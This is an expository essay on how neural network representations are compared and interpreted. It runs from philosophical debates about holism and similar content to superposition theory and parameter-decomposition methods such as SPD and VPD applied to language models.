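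Their more general objection is that similarity presupposes identity. Things are always similar in some respect, so a theory of similar content has to specify what the contents have in common. Some explanations also require identity rather than similarity. If someone wants a diamond and believes that a certain shop sells diamonds, we can explain why they go there. The explanation fails if the belief is about something merely similar to a diamond, such as a convincing imitation.

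Laakso and Cottrell can meet the first half of this objection. They compare networks by the pattern of distances between the states that the same colour samples produce in each. The method therefore presupposes that the samples are the same, but not that any contents are, and identical content is the limiting case in which all the distances agree. The second half is harder to answer, because we cannot tell from a correlation of 0.93 which explanations of one network also apply to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on connectionism similarly concludes that the method makes networks with different structures comparable, but that a theory of meaning based on similarity still faces severe obstacles in explaining what makes sentences true.

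### Matching points without labels

Laakso and Cottrell pair the points in two networks by the colours that cause them. The philosopher Evan Tiffany objected that this looks like cheating if content is supposed to depend only on relations inside a network. Churchland replied that the labels are unnecessary. If the typical points in two networks form the same irregular solid, one can lay the longest edge of one along the longest edge of the other and rotate until every corner meets its partner. If the solids differ slightly, one looks for the best fit and then calculates

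similarity = 1 − the average of |d − d′| / (d + d′),

where d and d′ are the lengths of matching edges.

Networks A and C show how this can go wrong. Both triangles have sides of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.67, so they match exactly, but only if A's red is paired with C's blue. By Churchland's criterion the two states have the same meaning, although one responds to red things and the other to blue things. Such an accident is much less likely with thousands of points than with three. Churchland also denies that a concept's content automatically connects it to anything outside the network. If so, a state's position cannot by itself explain what the state refers to, and an account of reference has to include the causes he left out.

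Symmetry also creates ambiguity, since a regular pentagon fits onto itself in ten ways. Churchland thought symmetrical arrangements were extremely unlikely in trained networks. The toy networks that store five features in two dimensions do form a pentagon, but only because their features are equally important and equally common.

### What each measure ignores

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have since devised many ways of comparing representations. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* says the field is "hopelessly replete with competing methods" and has not agreed on what it means for two systems to be alike. The table shows how several measures score networks A and C. All of them give A and B a perfect score of 1.

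| Measure | What it compares | Score for A and C | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA), with ordinary correlation | The two lists of distances, much as Laakso and Cottrell did | −0.16 | Overall scale |
| Churchland's formula, with the colours as labels | The length of each matching edge | 0.78 | Rotation and reflection, but not scale |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | The best-matching directions in the two spaces | 1 | Any stretching or skewing that can be undone |
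| Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) | The dot products between inputs, after subtracting the average vector | 0.64 | Rotation and overall scale |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, with one neighbour each | Which inputs are closest to each other | 0.67 | How far apart the neighbours are |

A claim that two networks are similar therefore means little without the name of the measure. (CCA has an easy time here because three points in two dimensions can always be stretched to fit three others, as long as neither set lies on a line.)

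None of these measures accounts for how the rest of the network uses the layer. Suppose two networks both have the hidden vectors of network A. In one, the output depends only on the first unit, which separates red from the other two colours. In the other, the output depends only on the second unit, which separates blue from the other two. Every measure gives the hidden layers a perfect score, although the networks use different units to do different jobs. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) note in *The topology and geometry of neural representations* that a table of distances abstracts from the roles of individual neurons. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that some of the contradictory findings about whether artificial networks resemble the primate visual system arose because researchers drew mistaken conclusions about mechanisms from RSA scores.

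### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. To compare vision and language models, they gave photographs to the former and matching captions to the latter, then measured how often photographs that the vision model represented close together had captions that the language model also represented close together. The overlap was greater for more capable models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1.

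*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that large models can appear to have similar representations simply because they are large. Linear CKA is the cosine between two tables of dot products, one for each network. An input's dot product with itself is always positive, so even unrelated tables resemble each other along the diagonal. For random vectors with d entries and n inputs, this makes the score about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated networks score about 0.09 if their layers have 100 units and about 0.8 if they have 4,000. Comparing each input's nearest neighbours in the two networks is much less vulnerable to this problem. With ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs, the overlap expected by chance is 1%, whatever the width.

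Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that each photograph went with the wrong caption, and recalculating the best score many times. They set the zero point at a score c that shuffled models rarely exceed, and rescaled the rest to

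(observed score − c)/(1 − c).

If c is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. After this correction, the convergence that CKA and similar global measures had shown largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far away those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues renamed the remaining claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, because Aristotle emphasised relations between things.

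*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical values. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. It joins all the inputs into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, and counts how many links the two models' trees share. (Networks A and C score 1, because both trees link red to orange and orange to blue.) More capable vision and language models generally agreed more on this measure too, even after correction, and the pattern recurred with video and text. The models therefore converge on which inputs go together across the whole space, not only among close neighbours.

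The agreement weakened when You and colleagues also required the lengths of shared links to match, by an amount that depended on how close the match had to be. At their middle setting, a shared link whose lengths differ by 1% counts for 37% of its full value, and one whose lengths differ by 10% counts for almost nothing. At the strictest setting, a difference of 0.1% is enough to discard a link, a standard that hardly any two networks could meet.

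These results favour a looser theory than Churchland's. He identified content with distances, but corrected measurements better support the claim that capable models represent the same things as similar than the claim that they represent them as similar to the same degree. Even the better-supported match is partial, and researchers have measured it mainly on photographs and captions of the same scenes.

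### Translating between models

Churchland's idea of matching points without labels now has a practical use. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated vectors from one text-embedding model into the space of another without any examples of the same text in both. They trained small networks to map each model's vectors into a common space and out again. Training rewarded translations that resembled the target model's own vectors, returned to their starting point when translated back, and preserved the similarities between texts. The best translations had a cosine similarity of about 0.92 with the vectors the target model produced for the same texts.

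This result is stronger evidence than a high similarity score, because a translation that swapped red and blue would have failed the final check. It suggests that these models arrange ordinary text irregularly enough to determine the right pairing, as Churchland expected. The result doesn't conflict with the finding that distances fail to converge, since a learned translation may stretch the space. But most of the models had learned from similar kinds of text, so the result is not evidence that the representations of any two competent systems could be translated into each other.

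Researchers also look for individual features that models share. Comparing separately trained dictionaries is unreliable, because even two dictionaries for one model can differ. In 2024 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders, which learn a single sparse code for two models. Each feature has one activation but two directions, one in each model. If one direction shrinks to nearly zero, the feature seems to belong to only the other model.

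That inference can fail. Julian Minder and colleagues reported in 2025 that the usual sparsity penalty made some features look exclusive to a chat model when its base model had them too. The opposite error is also possible, since describing two models with one code favors merging features that are only roughly alike. A shared code also ignores the angles between features. Like any dictionary, it leaves out the weights that use them, so two models might share a feature for French text even though one uses it to choose the next word and the other hardly uses it.

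### Holism without indivisibility

Holism about content is a claim about what fixes the meaning of a network's states. It differs from the strong thesis that a network has no functional parts, which is about which components perform tasks. The two are easy to confuse because both seem to imply that nothing in the network can be understood alone.

Holism can be true of a network with separable parts. Suppose that in networks A and C, a separate circuit sets each hidden unit. Each circuit has its own task, and an experimenter can remove either one without affecting the other. If content depends on distances, the vector (0.1, 0.2) still has different contents in the two networks, because orange and blue lie in different places in A than in C.

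The strong thesis can also be true when holism is false. A smoke detector could be made of a thousand interconnected units that settle into one pattern when there is smoke and another when there is not, with no smaller component performing an identifiable subtask. On a causal theory of content like Fodor's, the first pattern means smoke because smoke causes it. Its meaning does not depend on what any other state means, even though the detector has no functional parts.

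Holism makes it harder to say that two people share a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Francisco Calvo Garzón's objection that two people know such different things about their grandmothers that their concepts of a grandmother would hardly match. Nicholas Shea partly addresses this problem by treating clusters of activation vectors, rather than single vectors or units, as the items that have content. This makes it easier to find common items in networks of different designs. For example, two networks could both have a cluster for vowels even if one has twice as many hidden units.

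## Computation on superposed features

Storing overlapping features is different from computing with them. The pentagon network only stores its features, since each of the five has an output unit with its own ReLU. A network computes in superposition if it calculates more nonlinear functions of its features than it has nonlinear units. (Linear functions don't count, since later units can take any number of weighted sums of one layer.)

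Computing on superposed features is a greater threat than overlapping storage to the idea that networks have parts. If features overlap only in how they are stored, it may still be possible to find the units that produce or respond to each one. But if a network computes more functions than it has units to compute them, some units must serve several functions, and none of those units can be called the component for any one function.

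### Many ANDs from a few neurons

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024), in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, posed a test problem. A layer receives m features, each on or off, with only a few on at a time. For every pair of features, some weighted sum of the layer's activations must come within ε of 1 if both are on, and within ε of 0 otherwise. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so 100 features require 4,950 neurons.

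A layer can compute a score for each of the 28 pairs of eight features with only 14 neurons. Each feature corresponds to a corner of a cube, and each neuron takes a group of four corners as input. Six neurons take the faces, six take the rectangles that cut diagonally through the cube, and two take the two sets of four corners that share no edges. Each neuron adds up its four features, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. Any two corners appear together in exactly three groups, and any three corners in exactly one. The score for a pair is the average output of the three neurons that include both features.

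| Features on | Score of a pair with both on | Highest score of any other pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (no such pair) | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1 |

A threshold of 0.8 gives the correct result for all 28 ANDs when at most three features are on. With four on, some pairs score 1 even though their features are not both on, and this is the same score that a pair gets when its two features are the only ones on.

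Each neuron helps compute the ANDs of six pairs of features. If at most two features are ever on and the threshold is 0.5, removing any one neuron lowers six of the correct scores to 0.67 but changes no answers. Someone who removed the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of the ANDs depended on any of them.

Vaintrob and colleagues use random groups instead of a cube. Each of d neurons has a bias of −1 and connects to each feature, with weight 1, with probability

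p = log² m / √d.

About p²d = log⁴ m neurons then connect to both features of a given pair, and their average is the pair's score. The score goes wrong when some of these neurons also connect to another active feature. About p³d neurons connect to any given three features, so each extra active feature can distort the output of a fraction p of the pair's neurons. (In the cube, the fraction is a third.) For a fixed number of active features, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) bounds the error by a constant times log⁴ m/√d. A width proportional to log⁸ m/ε² therefore keeps the error below ε.

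The number of pairs grows as m², so this width is far smaller, but only when m is large. Even without the constants and the factor 1/ε², log⁸ m is about 5.2 million for 1,000 features, ten times the number of pairs. For a million features, it is 1.3 billion, compared with 500 billion pairs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also concludes that the result needs an explicit analysis at finite widths before it gives a practical estimate.

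The input features can also be in superposition. Each neuron's incoming weights are then the sum of the directions of all the features it connects to. Overlaps between these directions add noise, and the width has to grow roughly as √m. Errors would also build up across layers, so Hänni and colleagues alternate the AND layers with layers that reduce the noise. Up to logarithmic factors, a network of width d can then carry out a logical circuit of width d^1.5 on nearly all sparse inputs.

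Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough untrained layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable. This is another reason not to assume that a network uses everything a probe can read. In an early test with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, Vaintrob and colleagues froze a random layer, trained only the weights that read from it, and got errors comparable to those from training the whole network. They considered this weak evidence because they had not decided how small an error should count as success.

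*Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a small network on the AND problem and found that it learned dense circuits instead of the sparse groups used in the construction.

### How much a layer can compute

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derive lower limits on network size by counting the information the weights must hold. Suppose a network must be able to put 1,000 features into any order, with different weights for each order. There are 1,000! orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂ 1,000! ≈ 8,530 bits. At eight bits per weight, that takes 1,067 weights, and a square matrix needs at least 33 rows to hold them. The limit applies even with superposition, because the argument doesn't depend on how the network represents the features.

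The same reasoning applies to a network that must be able to compute any chosen list of m′ pairwise ANDs. It needs at least

Ω(√(m′ log m′)) neurons and Ω(m′ log m′) parameters,

where Ω means "at least, up to a constant factor". Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes the ANDs without error when only a fixed number of features are on. It uses

O(√m′ log m′) neurons and O(m′ log² m′) parameters,

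where O means "at most, up to a constant factor". With the constants set to 1 and natural logarithms, a million ANDs need between about 3,700 and 13,800 neurons. Conversely, n neurons can compute at most O(n²/log n) features, although they can store a number that grows exponentially with n.

The random construction is consistent with the lower bound, even though it gets about m²/2 ANDs from a layer whose width is only a power of log m. Adler and Shavit point out that it keeps its inputs and outputs out of superposition. It also computes the AND of every pair, so its neurons don't have to encode which pairs to compute. If a later layer used only particular ANDs, the weights that selected them would have to encode that choice.

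### Packing whole circuits into one network

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from ANDs to arbitrary small networks. Several randomly chosen neurons in a large network represent each neuron of a small one. Each of these neurons also represents neurons of other small networks and is sometimes wrong, but their average is nearly right if few of the small networks are active at once. To hold T small networks of n weights each, with k of the networks active at once, the large network needs about kTn weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its capacity therefore depends on its number of weights, not its number of neurons.

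Their error calculation for several layers turned out to be wrong, because noise from one layer grew too fast in the next. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, repaired the construction. They limit how far the stand-ins of different circuits can overlap, and require that inactive circuits ignore small inputs. Roughly

D²/(z²d²)

circuits of width d then fit into layers of width D when z circuits are active. For D = 1,000, d = 4 and z = 1, this gives 62,500 circuits, if one again ignores constants and logarithms. The corresponding formula for merely storing the circuits' variables gives about nine trillion.

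In practice, networks fall well short of either figure. *Rotations in Superposition* describes a test that used hand-set weights to fit 557 circuits of width 4, which would take up 2,228 neurons if kept separate, into a network of width 1,000. Each circuit repeatedly rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own angle when a switch is on. With one circuit active, all 557 did better than a trivial guess for two rotations, and the average circuit did so for four. With three active, at least one circuit failed at the first rotation. Once the noise was large enough to turn on neurons that should have been inactive, those neurons added more noise, and the errors spread through the network.

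Gibson (2025), in *Ping Pong Computation in Superposition*, eliminates the noise in the special case where exactly one circuit is active. For example, 64 circuits of width 2 can share eight blocks of two units, with each circuit identified by an ordered pair of blocks. For the circuit (3, 5), the input starts in block 3. A strong negative bias silences every block except block 5 in the next layer, and the weights from block 3 to block 5 perform the circuit's first step. The second step goes from block 5 back to block 3, and later steps continue to alternate between the two. By Gibson's formula, 11 more units are enough to keep track of the pair, so each layer has 27 units instead of 128. Gibson tested a single-layer version with 16,384 circuits of width 8.

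Many circuits use the same blocks in this network, but at any given step the weights from one block to another belong to only one circuit. Deleting the weights from block 3 to block 5 at the first step would disable circuit (3, 5) and leave the other 63 intact.

### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

These constructions show that weights can be set to compute on superposed features, but not that training produces such weights. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues seemed to have a trained example, which they called compressed computation and used to test attribution-based parameter decomposition. Their network had 50 ReLU neurons and appeared to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Most inputs were zero at any time, and the rest were random numbers between −1 and 1.

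The obvious alternative is to compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the others. When an ignored input is active, its expected squared error is

½ ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6 ≈ 0.1667,

so the average over all 100 functions is 0.0833. The trained network did better than this when its inputs were sparse.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network represented its inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, which were only nearly perpendicular. A residual connection carried the inputs past the neurons to the output, where the overlaps mixed a little of each input into the others. Bhagat and colleagues show that this is equivalent to training a simpler network on the labels

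y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the mixing matrix M comes from the overlaps. The neurons could therefore reduce the error by fitting the mixing term, without computing more than 50 ReLUs.

When Bhagat and colleagues set the mixing matrix M to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline loss of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. A network trained with mixing quickly returned to the baseline when they continued its training on clean labels, which suggests that the mixing did more than help training find a good solution. With random mixing matrices, the loss fell as the entries grew, up to a typical size of about 0.03. The neurons' input and output weights also lay mostly within the 50 dimensions that the mixing favoured.

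They could not explain everything the network did. They built weights from a factorisation of M alone, and these beat the baseline in a similar pattern, but had a higher loss than the trained network and were less sparse. The 0.0833 baseline is also exact only for clean labels. These gaps leave the mechanism uncertain, but they give little support to the original interpretation, which predicts an advantage on clean labels too.

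A small change to the training objective did produce computation in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and minimised the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Compared with the square, the fourth power favours moderate errors on every function over large errors on some. Suppose one network is off by 1 on half of its functions and exact on the rest, while another is off by 0.75 on all of them. The first has the lower mean squared error (0.5 against 0.56), but the second has the lower mean fourth power (0.32 against 0.5).

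Training with squared errors again produced a network that learned 50 functions and ignored the other 50. Training with fourth powers of the errors produced a network that computed all 100 about equally well, and the 50-function solution had about 28 times this network's loss. In the second network, each input strongly activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 combinations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activity caused by one input onto the neurons of another input whose combination was the same size. The strongest output was always the second input's. A network built from only the combinations and three numbers had 1.13 times the trained network's loss. The researchers do not fully understand what the remaining variation in the weights contributes.

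This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, at least with an unusual objective. It is less informative about deep networks. Linsefors and Bushnaq calculate that the largest errors first appear in the second layer, so a network with one hidden layer does not have to solve the hardest part of the problem.

### Signs of it in language models

The evidence from language models is limited. Hänni and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that small changes to GPT-2's activation vectors hardly affect its output, as one would expect if later layers corrected errors. They call this weak evidence, rightly, since a network could resist noise for other reasons.

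*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that a few individual neurons can account for a model's behaviour on a task. It repeats a case study that had used transcoders and gets similar results with neurons. This finding is consistent with either the presence or the absence of computation in superposition, since each function in the network trained with fourth powers also uses only a few of the 50 neurons. Distinguishing the two requires counting how many functions each neuron serves across many tasks.

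In *Rotations in Superposition*, Bushnaq gives an early impression of such a count. When he decomposed the weights of GPT-2 Small into simple pieces, he rarely found more pieces than a layer has neurons. He doubts that any current model comes close to the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight. The result depends on his method finding the right pieces, but it suggests that models may store many facts without a separate circuit for each. For instance, a single mechanism that produces "Paris" could supply both the location of the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France.

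### What a circuit has to itself

A network can compute with superposed features without separating them first. A single threshold unit can compute the AND of two features from the overlapping vector if its incoming weights are the sum of the two features' directions. Its input is then close to the number of those features that are on (0, 1 or 2), so a threshold of 1.5 gives the answer. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions the vector needs for every pairwise AND to work, with one unit per AND. For a million features in random directions, with 20 on, the leading terms of its formulas range from about 3,200 to 5,400 dimensions, depending on how one sets the threshold and counts errors.

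Many of these units take input from the same features, so a single input can make many of them fail together. Noise therefore has to stay small, and a deep network may have to reduce it repeatedly, but no layer needs a separate unit for each feature. If a researcher extracts a clean list of features and then explains how the network combines them, the explanation may include an extraction step that the network doesn't perform.

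Whether superposed functions are distinct mechanisms depends on their weights. In the cube network, each of the 28 ANDs has its own read-off weights but no hidden neurons of its own. Each of the 14 hidden neurons detects whether at least two of its four features are on, and removing a single AND from a neuron would change how it responds to other pairs. The hidden layer therefore divides more naturally into 14 detectors than into 28 ANDs.

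By contrast, each of Bushnaq and Mendel's packed circuits has its own term in the sum that makes up the weights, as the rose and the steak do, so one can subtract a circuit even though other circuits use the same neurons. Bushnaq and Mendel conclude that there is "no superposition in parameter space", meaning that a network cannot implement more distinct operations than it has weights. The four weights that rotate the pentagon carry out five associations, but these are better described as one operation, so they don't contradict this limit. A single angle determines all five, so nobody could change one association and keep the rest.

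The network trained with fourth powers lies between these cases. Each input has its own incoming weights and each output its own outgoing weights, so one can delete a function without changing the weights of the other 99. But training has made the outgoing weights almost exactly invert the whole matrix of incoming weights, so the best values for one function depend on the combinations that the others use.

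The inputs and outputs of this network are known, so researchers can easily tell which weights belong to which function. In a language model, they have only the combined weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a method that can split a weight matrix into more pieces than it has rows or columns, in case the matrix has more mechanisms than dimensions.

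## Decomposing a network's weights into mechanisms

The PDP group claimed that the same weights hold many items at once, so the most direct test is to look for separable mechanisms in the weights themselves. Since January 2025, overlapping groups of researchers have published three methods for this. Each method splits a trained network's weights into a sum of vectors, called parameter components, in the hope that each component is one mechanism.

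The rose-and-steak network shows how such a method can choose among the infinitely many ways of splitting the same weights. Let p and q be the sights of the rose and the steak, scaled to length one, and s and t their smells. The weights are

spᵀ + tqᵀ = ½(s + t)(p + q)ᵀ + ½(s − t)(p − q)ᵀ.

The left side has one table for each object, while the right side has one table for what the objects share and one for what distinguishes them. Both sums are exact, but when the rose appears, the steak's table on the left contributes nothing, so removing any part of it doesn't change the output. On the right side, the output for either object requires both tables. A method that minimizes the number of components used per input therefore selects the left side. It would select the right side if the network received only the combined sights p + q and p − q, so the decomposition it selects depends on the inputs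 as well as the weights.

Some associations cannot be separated from one another. For the four weights that rotate the pentagon, the outer products of the five associations would have to shrink to 0.4 times their size to sum to the real weights. When one feature is active, its own component would then supply 40% of the output and the other four would supply 60%, so one could not remove those four without changing the output. A decomposition therefore has to treat the rotation as a single two-dimensional mechanism. Requiring components to sum to the weights helps to distinguish separable items from one operation that serves many items.

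### From attributions to random removal

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. In their example, one mechanism in a network stores the fact that the sky is blue. The mechanism may involve many neurons in several layers, but they contend that a single vector in the space of all weights implements it. Changing the weights along this vector should alter the output only when the network uses the fact.

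APD trains a set of such vectors, called components, to sum to the network's weights. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then keeps only the components with the largest estimated effects and trains them to reproduce the network's output. A further penalty favours components that involve few directions and few layers.

In a toy network that compresses 40 features into 10 dimensions, APD found a component for each feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 6% too short. APD also found a component for each of the 100 functions in the compressed computation model, though that model probably does not compute them all in superposition. However, researchers had to choose in advance how many components to keep, and each component took as much memory as the whole network.

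Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced both problems. Their method, SPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of outer products,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

with more terms than the matrix has rows or columns if necessary. Each term is a rank-one matrix, or subcomponent, which reads activity along the direction v and writes along u. Subcomponents that work together can later be grouped into a full component.

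An auxiliary network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g for a given input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (indispensable). During training, SPD multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, anything from none to all of it remains. The altered network still has to match the original's output, while a penalty pushes the importance values down.

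SPD recovered the toy network's components with length errors of about 1%. The researchers also took the network that stores five features in two dimensions and inserted a matrix that only copies the two hidden values. SPD found five subcomponents in the weights that encode the features but only two in the copying matrix, although all five features pass through it. This result supports the reasoning about the rotated pentagon.

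The two methods gave different results for the compressed computation model. APD split the weights leaving the model's neurons into about 100 components, one per function, whereas SPD treated them as a single 50-dimensional mechanism. The researchers think APD was wrong because they had set it to keep the wrong number of components. But SPD also produced roughly one subcomponent per function when they set its penalty too high, though this made its reconstruction worse. A one-to-one match between components and functions can therefore result from the method's settings.

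Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to individual facts. They decomposed GPT-2 Small using two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Removing two rank-one pieces from the first MLP layer made "basketball" much less likely, and removing one piece did the same for "golf". Neither removal had much effect on unrelated facts.

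This comes close to functional discreteness, but only for one way of using each fact. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. Using so few sentences also leaves most of the network's components unused, and training can write new computations into them. Christensen and Smith changed the training to discourage this.

### Removing components in any combination

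The third method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), makes four demands of its components, as Bushnaq and colleagues explain:

- They must be faithful to the parameters, which means that they sum to the network's weights.
- They must be minimal, so that as few as possible are important for any input.
- They must be mechanistically faithful, so that the important components reproduce the output together with any selection of the others.
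- They must be simple, so that each contains as little machinery as possible.

Being able to remove all the unimportant components together does not satisfy the third demand. Suppose component A adds 5 to a score, B subtracts 5, and C adds 2.

| Components removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A and B | 2 |
| A only | −3 |
| B only | 7 |

An experimenter who removed A and B only as a pair would conclude that only C matters. VPD has to count both A and B as important because neither can be removed alone. Self-repair is the opposite problem: either of two components can be removed, but not both. In that case, the third demand requires VPD to count at least one of them as important.

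Random removal can detect a pair of large components like A and B, but it can miss the combined effect of many small ones. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant components each change a score by 0.1, with 50 raising it and 50 lowering it. Removing a random fraction of each typically changes the score by only 0.29. Completely removing only the 50 that lower the score raises it by 5. VPD therefore trains on random removals and also on removals chosen by an adversary, an optimiser that tries to do as much damage as possible.

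Limiting subcomponents to rank one does not guarantee simplicity either, because two unrelated mechanisms that write along the same direction add up to one rank-one matrix. VPD therefore adds a penalty of s log₂(1 + s) for a subcomponent that is fully important at s token positions in a batch. Splitting a subcomponent that is important at 100 positions into two that are important at 50 each lowers the total penalty from 666 to 567.

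Bushnaq and colleagues use a lookup table to show why the third demand matters. The table has a separate component for each training input, chosen to give the right output for that input and declared unimportant for all the others. A final component, declared unimportant for every input, makes the components sum to the network's weights.

Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, which doubles its input, and its training inputs are 1, 2 and 3. The lookup table has three components of 2 and a remainder of −4. The components and remainder sum to 2, and the table reproduces every training output with one simple component per input. But keeping a second component makes the network quadruple its input, so the table fails the third demand.

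The example illustrates a distinction in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) between matching a model's outputs and matching the internal steps that produce them. The paper defines the second kind of match by comparing intermediate activations, whereas VPD trains only on the final output. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that perfectly reproducing the activations would also reproduce noise from superposition that doesn't affect the output. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the case for VPD's components depend heavily on how well the network performs when they are removed.

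### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, and about 10,000 were in use after training. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) were important at each token position.

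The table shows how well the model predicted text under different rules for removing subcomponents. The last column gives the share of the original model's training computation that would have produced the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
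| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A small fraction of the subcomponents thus accounts for most of what the model does at any one position. But with only that fraction, the model predicts only as well as it did 12% of the way through training, so the description leaves out much of what it learned later.

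Each matrix has an average of about 415 subcomponents in use, and a rank-one subcomponent generally involves every connection in its matrix. A single weight can therefore be the sum of hundreds of contributions, as the PDP group would have expected from superposed storage. Many of these contributions still have recognisable roles. For example, one subcomponent responds to the word "it", and several others respond to the first character of an emoticon.

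VPD also seems to avoid the splitting that affects dictionaries. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available varied eightfold. Transcoders trained for comparison used nearly all their available features. This is good evidence that VPD does not simply use as many subcomponents as it is given.

Another comparison replaced all four MLP layers at once. Transcoders trained to preserve the model's output added less loss than VPD, but only under the conditions they had trained in. When those trained on the original model's activations received activations altered by earlier transcoders, their added loss rose to about 3. VPD's added loss stayed between about 0.3 and 0.4 under every condition. The transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another's errors, which is a good reason not to treat a replacement network as a description of the original.

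### Components that span attention heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but the subcomponents in this model's attention layers generally have weights in several heads. This alone is weak evidence that the heads share a function, since a subcomponent's weights in a given head could have no effect on the output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore traced what some of the subcomponents did in the second layer, which has six heads.

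An attention score is the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from an earlier one. Splitting the query and key matrices into subcomponents turns each score into a sum of contributions, one for each pair of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent. One pair was important at nearly every position and favoured recent tokens in several heads. When the researchers removed its query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head where it had been high. Removing other query subcomponents made no visible difference. Analysing each head separately would have split this mechanism into several parts.

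Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It affects attention by matching key subcomponents that respond to words like "it" or "there", so it usually matters only when one of those words comes earlier. It responds to the verb without help from other components, much as a component with Bechtel's first-order independence would, but its effect depends on them.

### How far the components can be removed

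VPD meets the third demand least well. Bushnaq and colleagues tested it by letting an adversary choose which supposedly unimportant subcomponents to remove, and by how much. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, to measure how far the predictions moved from the original model's.

| Steps taken by the adversary | Divergence |
|---|---|
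| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If this divergence is calculated in the usual way, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would score less than 11, so after 320 steps the damaged model is much worse than one that ignores its input.

Some failure of this kind is inevitable if networks compute in superposition, because inactive circuits then contribute small errors that normally cancel, and an adversary can keep the errors that point one way and remove the rest, as in the example with 100 components. To limit this effect, the researchers made the adversary use the same removals for all 128 passages in a batch, so that it could not tailor them to one passage. The remaining failure is harder to attribute to quirks of particular inputs, and the researchers think a much more robust decomposition is possible. They do not know how much robustness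 is enough, and suggest considering which removals someone would realistically want to make.

The adversary also changes the explanation of a single prediction. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six subcomponents raises this to 0.895. They form two simple pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other responding to "lost". But when an adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to keep as well, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six don't suppress the pathways that favour other words. A search that took the adversary into account kept 150 subcomponents, and the adversary then lowered the probability only to 0.443.

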